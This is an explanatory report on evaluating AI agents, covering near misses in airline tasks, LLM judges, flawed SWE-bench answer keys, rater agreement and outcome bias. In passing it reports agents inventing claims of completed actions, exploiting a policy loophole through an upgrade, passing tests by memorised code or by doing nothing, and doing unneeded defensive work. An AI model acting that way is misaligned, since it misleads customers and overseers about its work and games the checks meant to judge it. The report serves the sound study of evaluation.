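Six agents each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the conversations in which an agent changed the database. The most common fault was moving a customer to a new flight without checking that it was available. Agents that broke the policy outright more often did not clearly have more near misses, so neither count can replace the other.

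The accuracy of this test depends heavily on the program that searches the log. Rabinovich and colleagues had AI models write the program, then compared its results with labels that one of the researchers had assigned by hand to about 400 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's version matched all the labels. GPT-5.1 Codex's version found every near miss too, but around 60% of its alarms were false.

An LLM judge can also look for skipped checks if it has the right information. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where a script handles every customer correctly. A program then introduces a single fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, and replays the rest. Each trajectory's label is therefore known for certain without human marking. The test set had 100 clean trajectories and 300 faulty ones, 175 of which still ended in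 the right refund or handover to a person.

One judge, built on the small open model Qwen2.5 14B, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 45% of those 175 trajectories. Im cites this figure as the share of hidden defects that judges detect, but it overstates their ability, because the same judge flagged 33% of the clean trajectories. Mohammadi compared faulty trajectories with the clean ones they came from and found that the faults raised the flag rate by only about five percentage points.

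The same model did much better when it was given every step and instructed to check each one against the desk's written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged and none of the clean trajectories. It still rarely checked the reply itself. In 50 trajectories the agent ended with an invented promise or claim, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The model flagged nine of these, eight of which used the same sentence about a voucher.

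Those results come from faults that a program inserted one at a time, and real faults may be harder to spot. When Mohammadi had a model handle 60 conversations at the support desk, automatic checks found faults in 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of those. This may partly explain why Im's judges, which also saw the tool calls, did so poorly.

Mohammadi also wrote eight rules for the support desk. They caught every example of four kinds of fault and none of the other two, which no rule covered. One of the missed faults was looking up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy. An extra rule requiring a fixed order of tools caught all 50 examples, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real conversations that had passed the automatic checks. Rules catch only the faults their writers anticipated, and stricter rules can penalise an agent for taking a different but acceptable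 route.

### Faulty answer keys

In software, the answer key is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for coding agents, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a fix without seeing the tests and succeeds if its code passes all of them. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, of two main kinds:

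- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work the agent had no reason to do. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

OpenAI picked problems its model had struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed".

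The tests have these faults partly because, as OpenAI explains in another post, programmers write tests to check one specific change and do not try to define what every possible solution must do. The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. A model that has memorized an unstated function name can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail, so a faulty test can reward memorization instead of programming skill.

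Work that people would reject can also pass tests. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

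According to a summary by the developer site daily.dev, some of the reasons for rejection were faults that better tests could have caught, such as breaking unrelated code or failing at the main task. Others concerned code quality, which is harder to test. METR cautions that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The study therefore shows that test scores can overstate the usefulness of an agent's first attempt, but not that the agent could never produce acceptable code.

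The answer key for an airline task can be disputed because the airline's policy is unclear. *Soteria* (2026) records a τ²-bench conversation in which a customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, but *Soteria* classes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. The final database matched the key, so whoever wrote the key probably expected the upgrade.

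*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks for which the policy does not determine a single correct answer. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised all seven and 22 other airline tasks but kept the policy's wording. For two tasks that depend on the same clause, one revised key allows a workaround and the other forbids it. No scoring method can resolve that conflict, because the airline would have to decide what its clause means.

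### What a program can check once someone has written the rule

Rules work well where the policy is clear and the facts are in a database. The airline's booking software does not check the conditions for cancelling, but *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a set of rules that does. When tested on the 49 writes from the answer keys, the rules blocked none. In one live conversation, they stopped an agent from changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket. The answer key included the same change, but only after an upgrade to a higher class. A rule can therefore check the order of actions as well as the actions themselves.

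A scoring rule can also use facts the agent never had. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that each model tested broke company policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases because it lacked the facts that made the action forbidden. A program with access to those facts can detect the violations, but this measures compliance rather than the quality of the agent's decisions.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every check on individual actions but still break the policy as a whole. For example, an agent with a limit of $500 per refund could pay one customer $1,200 in three instalments. A program can catch this, but only if someone has thought to write a rule about the total.

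Developers also have to test the rules themselves. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports an error in a program that labelled policy violations in τ-bench conversations. The program matched actions to their results using an ID that most conversations reuse, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers found the error by rewriting every rule from the policy text and comparing the labels.

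Rules that only forbid things create a further problem in training, because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing. In one experiment, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained an airline agent to prefer compliant behaviour to violations. The agent stopped making changes to the database. It made none in 60 test conversations, yet it still passed 31.7% of them, presumably for the same reason that empty responses pass some τ-bench tasks.

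AI can help write the checks. Sharma, Barke and Zorn's *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and tests its trajectories against them. But general coding assistants do not yet write checks reliably. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had AI write evaluation code for 20 agents. Without specialist guidance, the code ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt in only 17.5% of cases. Guidance on how to design evaluations raised this to 65%. Some unguided assistants planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords.

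For the airline, a program can check that the agent looked up the booking before cancelling it and gave the tool the right reservation number. It can also check three of the four grounds for cancelling against the records. The fourth, insurance that covers the customer's reason, is less clear-cut because customers explain their reasons in their own words. "My mother is unwell and I need to stay with her" may or may not count as a medical reason. A person or a language model has to interpret the sentence and judge whether the agent should have asked another question before it refused.

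## How far qualified people agree about agents' decisions

If one clerk counts a parent's illness as a medical reason and another does not, the airline cannot simply treat either verdict as correct. The value of human judgement as a reference therefore depends partly on how often qualified people agree. They tend to agree on whether an agent finished its task, but less on whether it chose well. There are exceptions, and some of the difference comes from how researchers ask the question.

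### Whether the task was done

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students review 931 attempts by agents at tasks in Android apps. Two to four students independently marked each attempt as a success or a failure. On average, pairs of students gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time. About 53% of the attempts counted as successes in the final labels, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa roughly 0.77.

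Agreement is similar for agents that work across several desktop programs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second annotator relabelled 30% of the trajectories of three agents. The two annotators agreed in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent, about whether the task had been fully completed, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. They also marked the step at which each failed attempt went wrong, but the detailed agreement figures cover only completion.

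Ma, Feng and colleagues at Apple had three experts label the same 100 trajectories of agents that work with images and software tools (*MM-ToolSandBox*, 2026). Their agreement was 0.782, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters.

Completion is harder to judge when the user's request leaves room for interpretation. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), outside annotators reviewed 106 attempts at web tasks, with at least two people for each. They judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.53 to 0.57. If an agent is asked to book a restaurant table through the booking site Resy but books the right table through OpenTable instead, some users would be satisfied and others would not, so even a verdict on completion can depend on a guess about what the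 user wanted.

### How well the agent worked

The same annotators also judged how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met, which Rosset and colleagues call the process. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password can get full marks for process, even though the user does not get the product. Kappa for the process judgements fell to between 0.36 and 0.45.

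This is useful evidence because the people and the trajectories were the same for both questions. But the process score covers execution as well as decisions, so an agent loses marks both for choosing the wrong product and for failing to use a search filter. Annotators gave a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted 0.8 or more as a pass. Two people who gave 0.78 and 0.82 would therefore be recorded as disagreeing. This cutoff may account for part of the drop.

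Im's two annotators also agreed less on whether an agent was right to change the database than on whether it handled the customer's request correctly.

### Rating 1,236 scientific decisions

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) looks more closely at individual decisions, using neuroscience data. Laboratories publish recordings of brain activity in many different formats, so anyone who wants to combine them has to convert them first. The study gave this job to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agents received the data, code and research paper from each of eight studies of mice, and attempted each conversion three times. A simple program called a decoder then learned from the converted data to predict, for example, the animal's position from its brain activity.

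The instructions for the conversion leave many choices to the agent, such as which trials and neurons to exclude, how to divide time into bins, and what an ambiguously named variable means. Many of these choices have several defensible answers, but a subtle mistake can make the whole dataset useless.

The final results did not reliably show whether these choices were sound. In one run, the agent used time bins so wide that they removed much of the moment-to-moment change in brain activity that such recordings are meant to capture. The decoder still scored higher than it did on data the researchers had converted themselves. On another dataset, the results did not match because Codex recorded a variable in seconds and the researchers had used minutes. The instructions had not specified a unit, and the difference did not affect the task.

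Zhang and Branson therefore had two people rate the decisions themselves. The researchers had written a reference solution for each dataset, and the two evaluators independently compared 1,236 decisions with these solutions. They graded each decision as incorrect, concerning, ok, a match for the reference, or better than the reference. Their grades had a correlation of 0.607, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

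When Zhang and Branson merged the top three grades into "acceptable" and the bottom two into "unacceptable", the evaluators agreed on 90% of the decisions. That figure overstates their agreement, because most of the decisions were acceptable. The first evaluator rejected 159 decisions and the second rejected 154, but of the 218 that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 95 (44%). These counts give a kappa of about 0.55. Both evaluators had the reference solution to compare with, and people without one might well agree less.

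AI judges then rated the same decisions with the same grades. The table counts a decision as faulty if the first evaluator rejected it.

| Rater | Faulty decisions caught (of 159) | Acceptable decisions rejected (of 1,077) |
|---|---|---|
| Second human evaluator | 95 | 59 |
| Claude, with reference solution | 114 | 219 |
| Codex, with reference solution | 137 | 332 |
| Claude, without it | 45 | 87 |
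| Codex, without it | 89 | 234 |

The judges' grades had a correlation with the human grades of only about 0.25 without the reference solution and about 0.50 with it. With the reference, the judges caught more of the faulty decisions than the second human did, but they also rejected about four to six times as many acceptable ones, often because the agent's solution differed superficially from the reference. The two judges also agreed with each other more closely (a correlation of 0.726) than the two people did, so they were applying a fairly consistent standard that differed from the human one.

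The reference solutions made the judges much more useful, but a scientist had to study each paper and write the solution. For a decision that nobody has worked through in advance, the relevant figure is 0.25.

### When to interrupt an agent

People may agree even less about when an agent should stop or ask for help. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the record of a coding agent that struggled but eventually fixed a bug in an astronomy package after 56 actions. For each action, the annotators could say that the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives, or clarify what it was unsure about. They worked separately, using the same written rubric, under which interruptions should be rare.

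The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that can be used for more than two annotators, was 0.047, barely above chance. Kappa for pairs of annotators ranged from −0.181 to 0.349, and the pair with the lowest kappa had no flagged action in common. The annotators also disagreed about the kind of help the agent needed, and their agreement on "clarify" was worse than chance.

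The result comes from a single trajectory with 29 flags in total, so a few different choices could have changed it considerably. It suggests that the timing of an interruption can be very subjective, but cannot show how subjective it usually is.

In a later correction to the paper, Modgil withdrew the original explanation of why an automatic monitor of the agent's simulated "frustration" kept raising alarms. The annotators did not use the monitor, so the correction does not affect their agreement figures.

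Exact matching may also overstate the annotators' disagreement, since it counts flags on actions 33 and 34 as a mismatch. A larger study, *LongRCA Bench* (2026), suggests that near misses explain only part of the disagreement. In that study, 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused the failure in long agent trajectories. In 310 comparisons between two students, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time. Allowing a gap of up to five steps raised this only to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

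### Where the pattern breaks

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another study of failed decisions, had three annotators look for the decisive error in each trajectory. Their kappa was 0.91 on conversations from τ²-bench, higher than in any of the completion studies above, and 0.674 on longer programming tasks. The researchers left the hardest cases out of the programming figure, dropping the 24 of 110 trajectories in which no two annotators had chosen the same step.

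A written policy probably helps annotators agree, because they can point to the moment when the agent broke it. The question they are asked also affects agreement. Im's annotators worked on conversations from the same benchmark but had to decide whether the agent had made a mistake at all, which may be harder than finding the worst mistake.

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also found good agreement on a question about choices. The researchers stopped agents' trajectories at a risky moment and had a model produce the next thought and action. In one scenario, a user has asked for the computer to shut down at midnight, but a video editor is still open and the system warns that data may be lost. Three people labelled each of 243 responses, and each response was used for one of three questions.

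| Question | Possible labels | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well did the agent's reasoning recognise the risk? | 4 | 63.8% | 0.512 |
| What kind of action did the agent take? | 6 | 78.4% | 0.729 |
| Was the action safe? | 2 | 88.9% | 0.759 |

Annotators agreed most on the last question, even though it required them to judge the agent's choice, perhaps because the question was narrow. An action counted as safe if it avoided or guarded against the particular risk in the scenario, even if a better action was available. Waiting for the video editor to finish and asking the user first could both be safe, so annotators who preferred different options could still give the same label.

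Shang and colleagues dropped eight of their initial 251 responses, four because the user's request was too ambiguous to judge and four because more than one label was defensible. Eight cases are too few to change the agreement figures much. But a benchmark that removes such cases can't test how an agent handles them, and a real agent will meet ambiguous requests.

Finer labels can also reduce agreement when annotators describe agents' behaviour rather than judge its quality. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), human annotators labelled what agents were doing in 90 trajectory excerpts. Kappa was 0.814 for broad types of action but 0.436 for narrower subtypes.

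These studies used different tasks, raters and statistics, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Together, they suggest that agreement depends more on how many reasonable answers a question allows than on whether it concerns a decision. An airline's clerks would probably agree on whether the policy permitted a refund but disagree on the best moment to offer a voucher. The airline could get more consistent ratings by asking only narrow questions, but it would then learn only whether its agent avoided clear mistakes.

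### What one rater's reliability allows

Disagreement between people limits how closely any evaluator can match them. Suppose each rating is a score shared by all raters plus the rater's own error. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the correlation between two raters equals the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from the shared score. This share is the reliability of a single rater, and for Zhang and Branson's evaluators it would be 0.607.

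Now suppose a perfect evaluator always reports the shared score. It would still not match an individual rater perfectly, because that rater makes errors. Its correlation with the rater would be the square root of the reliability:

√0.607 ≈ 0.78

The AI judges' correlation was about 0.50 with the reference solution and 0.25 without it, which is 64% and 32% of the 0.78 that a perfect evaluator could achieve. An evaluator could exceed 0.78 by learning one rater's habits, including the mistakes, but that would not make it better at judging decisions.

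Averaging several raters reduces the effect of their individual errors. If one rater has reliability r, the reliability of the average of n similar raters is:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For four raters, this gives (4 × 0.607) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.607), or about 0.86.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation a perfect evaluator could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
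| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few raters, but a small panel helps little where people hardly agree. If Modgil's alpha of 0.047 were the true reliability of one rater, the average of four would have a reliability of about 0.16, and it would take more than 80 raters to reach 0.8. That alpha comes from one trajectory, which is too little evidence to plan a panel on, but the calculation shows why an airline should try to improve a vague question before it pays more people to answer it.

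The formula relies on the raters' errors being independent. If two raters have learned the same wrong rule, their shared mistake counts as part of the shared score, and averaging won't remove it. Zhang and Branson's evaluators worked from the same reference solutions, so an error in a solution could have misled them both.

### Why raters disagree

Suppose two clerks review the agent's refusal to cancel a trip for the customer whose mother is unwell, and only one agrees with the refusal. The airline needs to know why they disagree, because carelessness, an unclear rubric and a difference in values call for different remedies.

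One clerk may have missed the message in which the customer mentioned insurance. To measure this kind of error, the airline can wait a few weeks and then mix some conversations the clerk has already judged into their work. A clerk who often reverses earlier verdicts without new information is either unreliable or judging very close cases. The airline can also show the clerk the evidence and see whether they change their verdict.

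Rosset and colleagues similarly showed annotators the verdict and reasoning of an automatic verifier after the annotators had given their own verdicts. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was completed, nearly always from success to failure after the verifier had identified a fault they had missed. Many of the verdicts they changed were therefore probably oversights, although some annotators may have deferred to the verifier when their own verdict was right.

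If the rubric is unclear, the clerks may each be careful and consistent but apply different rules. One may count a relative's illness as a "medical reason", while the other counts only the traveller's own. The airline can write down a definition and have both clerks rate new conversations, and if they now agree, the unclear rubric caused the earlier disagreement.

One of Modgil's annotators first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently thinking the task was to describe each step. Modgil discarded those labels and explained the task again, and the annotator then flagged no more than 15 actions. A clearer rubric is not always enough to produce good agreement. Agreement on "clarify" was still below chance after the second explanation, and kappa on policy compliance did not improve among Im's annotators after they met to align their criteria.

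Two careful teams can also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successful, and considered eight of them failures.

The clerks may also agree on all the facts and on what the policy means, but want different things. One may think the agent should have asked another question because the customer was in distress. The other may think a quick, clear refusal was kinder than raising false hopes. Neither more careful reading nor a better definition of "medical reason" will settle this. A disagreement suggests such a difference if it continues after discussion and the same people or roles keep taking the same side, for example if customer-service staff regularly favour another question and finance staff do not. The airline's managers then have to decide which priority its agent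 should follow.

These causes are easier to separate if raters record more than a verdict. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, two experts listed the actions that went beyond what the task needed. They also recorded the evidence for each action, how far the agent had gone, and a short reason for their label. If two experts list different actions, one may have missed something. If they list the same actions but disagree about how excessive they were, they are probably applying different standards.

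### Turning several verdicts into one reference

To score an agent, an evaluator usually needs one label for each decision. Evaluators can combine conflicting verdicts in several ways, each based on assumptions about why the raters disagreed.

The simplest way to combine raters' judgements is a majority vote, which *TRAJDEBUG* and Ma and colleagues both used. It works well if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and the raters make their mistakes independently. If three such raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. But on a deceptive case where each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right 35% of the time.

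A majority vote also discards minority views. Of the 56 actions, 23 were flagged by at least one of Modgil's annotators, but only six were flagged by a majority. The vote would label the other 17 as moments when the agent needed no help, even though one annotator in three thought it needed help.

Another approach is adjudication, in which the raters discuss their disagreements or another person decides. The students in the mobile-phone study settled theirs by discussion, as did the experts for *ParanoiaEval*, which uses only the records on which they reached consensus. Discussion is good for correcting oversights, because one rater can show the other what they missed. But it assumes that the better argument wins, rather than the more senior or more stubborn person. If the raters disagreed about values, the final label may only reflect which of them gave way.

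Adjudicated labels can also hide how uncertain the original verdicts were. Shang and colleagues avoid this by storing the final labels separately from the individual ones, so someone who uses the final labels can still find out which ones were contested. In their study, all three annotators agreed on 165 of the 243 responses, two agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a third method, which gives more weight to better raters without needing an answer key. It starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater approves good decisions and rejects bad ones, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

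Suppose the method has estimated that Ana rejects 90% of bad decisions and 10% of good ones, while Ben and Chloe each reject 60% of bad decisions and 40% of good ones. Ana rejects a decision that the other two approve. The probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the decision is bad, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is good. If half of the agent's decisions are bad, there is an 80% chance that this one is, so the method classifies it as bad. If only one decision in ten is bad, the chance is 31%, and the method classifies it as good.

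The basic form of the method assumes that every decision has one correct label, that each rater's error rates are the same in every case, and that raters err independently. If Ben and Chloe share a mistaken reading of the fare rules, their agreement will make them look reliable and Ana look careless. The method would also treat a clerk with unusual values as inaccurate.

Finally, an evaluator can keep the full spread of answers. If three out of five clerks approve a refusal, the reference records 60% approval instead of a pass. Modgil recommends this approach, with many annotators, for the timing of interruptions. Keeping the spread preserves careless errors as well as real differences of opinion, so the evaluator still has to find out why people disagreed.

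The spread is also less informative when the panel is small or unrepresentative. If 60% of all qualified clerks would approve, the approval rate in a random panel of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and in a panel of 100 by about 5. The panel also has to represent the people whose views should count, who might include customers as well as clerks.

An agent must either refuse a cancellation or allow it, so the airline still needs a rule for what to do when clerks disagree. It could let the agent refuse alone when at least 90% of clerks would approve the refusal, and pass more divisive cases to a person. The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong refusal does and how many cases its staff can handle.

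## When human judgement is accurate

Clerks who agree can still be wrong if they share a mistake, and adding more clerks with the same training does not remove the mistake.

Suppose the clerks score each decision out of ten, and every score contains two errors. One is a bias, b, that all the clerks share. The other is random, differs from clerk to clerk and has a standard deviation of s. If the random errors are independent, the squared error of the average of n clerks will typically be:

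b² + s² ÷ n

If the clerks all rate polite agents two points too high (b = 2), and their random error s is also two points, the squared error is 4 + 4 = 8 for one clerk, 5 for the average of four clerks and 4.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding more clerks never brings it below 4. Averaging many ratings of the same conversation by a single clerk doesn't remove that clerk's bias either. A very consistent clerk has a small s but may still have a large b.

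### Scoring raters without an answer key

Employers would like to tell good raters from bad ones even when nobody knows the correct answers. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to do this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, combines the two:

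index = variation between different cases ÷ variation between repeated ratings of the same case

A clerk gets a low score either by giving almost every conversation the same mark, which leaves little variation on the top of the fraction, or by guessing, which puts a lot of variation on the bottom.

The index works moderately well on tasks that do have correct answers. When 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target, their ranking on the index had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. But for the golfers, a simple measure of how close each player came to the group's average shot had a correlation of 0.89.

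A rater who is wrong can also score high on the index. In this invented example, two clerks each rate four conversations twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Dana's ratings depend only on the agent's tone. Eli's ratings depend on whether the agent followed the policy, but they are less consistent.

| Agent's decision | Tone | Dana's ratings | Eli's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Polite | 9, 9 | 9, 7 |
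| Correct refusal | Curt | 2, 3 | 7, 9 |
| Forbidden cancellation | Polite | 9, 8 | 3, 1 |
| Forbidden cancellation | Curt | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

The top of the fraction is twice the variance of a clerk's four average ratings, because each conversation has two ratings. The bottom is the average variance within each pair of ratings. Dana's index is 28.3 ÷ 0.25, or about 113, while Eli's is 24 ÷ 2, or 12. Dana scores nine times as high as Eli despite preferring a polite mistake to a curt but correct refusal. A panel of people like Dana would also agree almost perfectly. The airline could drop a rater for a low index, but a high one shows only that the rater is measuring something consistently.

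### A regular environment and prompt feedback

Asking how a rater could have learned to make a judgement helps us tell whether they are measuring the right thing. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied skilled decision makers such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions.

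Accurate human judgement depends on two conditions. The first is an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The second is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one neonatal unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, and researchers later identified the signs the nurses had used. Stock traders have no comparable signs to learn, because a share's price already reflects what the public knows about it.

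People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and felt the patients' tongues to confirm his hunches. He didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

Professionals can also be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but miss signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is usual and that people rarely notice the limits of their skill, so a rater's confidence is weak evidence that the rater is right.

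Judgements about changes to a company's code partly meet the two conditions. Programs behave predictably, and a programmer who makes a mistake often finds out within minutes, when a test fails. An experienced programmer's feeling that a change will cause a crash is therefore useful evidence. But programmers may take months to find out that a change is hard to maintain, so they get less feedback on their opinions of a design. Most programmers also learned from code written by people, and an agent's mistakes may look different.

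Refund decisions under a written policy are even more regular, because the policy and the booking record settle most cases. But customers are pleased to get a refund the policy forbids and may complain about a justified refusal, so a clerk who learns from their reactions will tend to become too generous. The airline can correct this by checking a sample of each clerk's decisions and giving the clerk the results within days. Clerks can also look up the fare and the purchase date, so they often don't need intuition.

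A year-long research plan meets neither condition well. A scientist sees few such plans through to the end, and each result depends on luck, staff and money as well as on the plan. Most plans that reviewers reject never go ahead, and funding helps the ones they accept, so the accepted plans may do well even if the reviewers have no skill at choosing. Some parts of a plan are easier to assess, such as whether the proposed measurements could answer the question. Other parts are safer to calculate than to judge from experience. In an early study that Kahneman co-wrote, expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose sample sizes poorly when they relied on intuition.

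When cues are weak, a statistical formula is often more accurate than a person because it applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas were clearly more accurate than human judges in 63 and less accurate in eight. Building a formula, however, requires many similar cases and a reliable measure of success. An airline may have both for predicting which refunds customers will dispute, but a laboratory choosing next year's research has neither.

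### Outcome bias

A skilled rater may still judge a decision unfairly after learning how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

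Across pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

A student might suspect that a physician knew more than the description mentioned, so another experiment used simple gambles. In one case, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Learning what the other option would have produced also distorts ratings.

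*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too.

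This is good evidence that the effect is real, but it comes from a single scenario. Every participant also learned the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 work. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related finding, that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

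Outcome bias also affects evaluations of professional work. In auditing experiments, evaluators marked down staff who had been suitably sceptical if their extra checks found nothing wrong. Raters could easily penalise an agent in the same way for asking a sensible question whose answer changed nothing.

Raters should therefore see what the agent knew but not the outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful when it gives a clue to what the decision maker knew. Raters need such clues less when they judge an agent, because its log records every message and tool result it received before it chose.

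To apply this, the airline could cut each log off right after the decision. Raters would see the policy, the conversation up to that point and the agent's choice, but not the customer's reply, the satisfaction score or the results of any alternative. After recording a verdict, they could read the rest and judge how well the agent carried out its choice. The airline should also mix disputed cases with ordinary ones, because raters who know that every case led to a complaint already know something about the outcome.

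### Letting others challenge the labels

Experts also make many mistakes unrelated to hindsight. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check factual claims in long research reports written by AI. The specialists worked on questions from fields in which they had published, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences from the reports into which the researchers had inserted an error. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% of them right.

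The specialists were too trusting. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained an inserted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They labelled 56 claims wrongly. Only 23 claims were sound, so at least 33 of these mistakes were false claims they accepted.

Huang and colleagues then let AI systems challenge the labels, a method they call audit-then-score. An AI fact-checker reviews each claim and, if it disagrees with the label, must submit evidence and a written argument. A specialist compares these with the reasons for the label and changes the label if the fact-checker has the better case. The researchers score the fact-checker only after these corrections. The specialists completed three rounds, each with a stronger fact-checker, and the accuracy of their labels rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%.

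The published percentages imply these counts for the first round of challenges:

| Expert's first label | AI fact-checker | Claims | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The fact-checker was right about 104 claims, or 73%, on its own, so the experts and the fact-checker together did better than either alone. The experts usually accepted good challenges and rejected bad ones. But the method corrected none of the 16 shared mistakes, because it sends a claim back to an expert only when the fact-checker disagrees with the claim's label.

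*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon article by some of the researchers, attributes the improvement to the change of task. An expert who starts from nothing has to find and interpret the evidence, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments. This explanation is plausible, but the experts also spent more time on the disputed claims, which may account for part of the gain. Because most of the hidden claims were false, the results are better evidence about catching errors than about recognising sound claims.

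Experts spent more than 400 hours on the whole benchmark of 944 claims. On the main test set, about two-thirds of their time went into the initial labels, and each round of challenges took less time than the one before.

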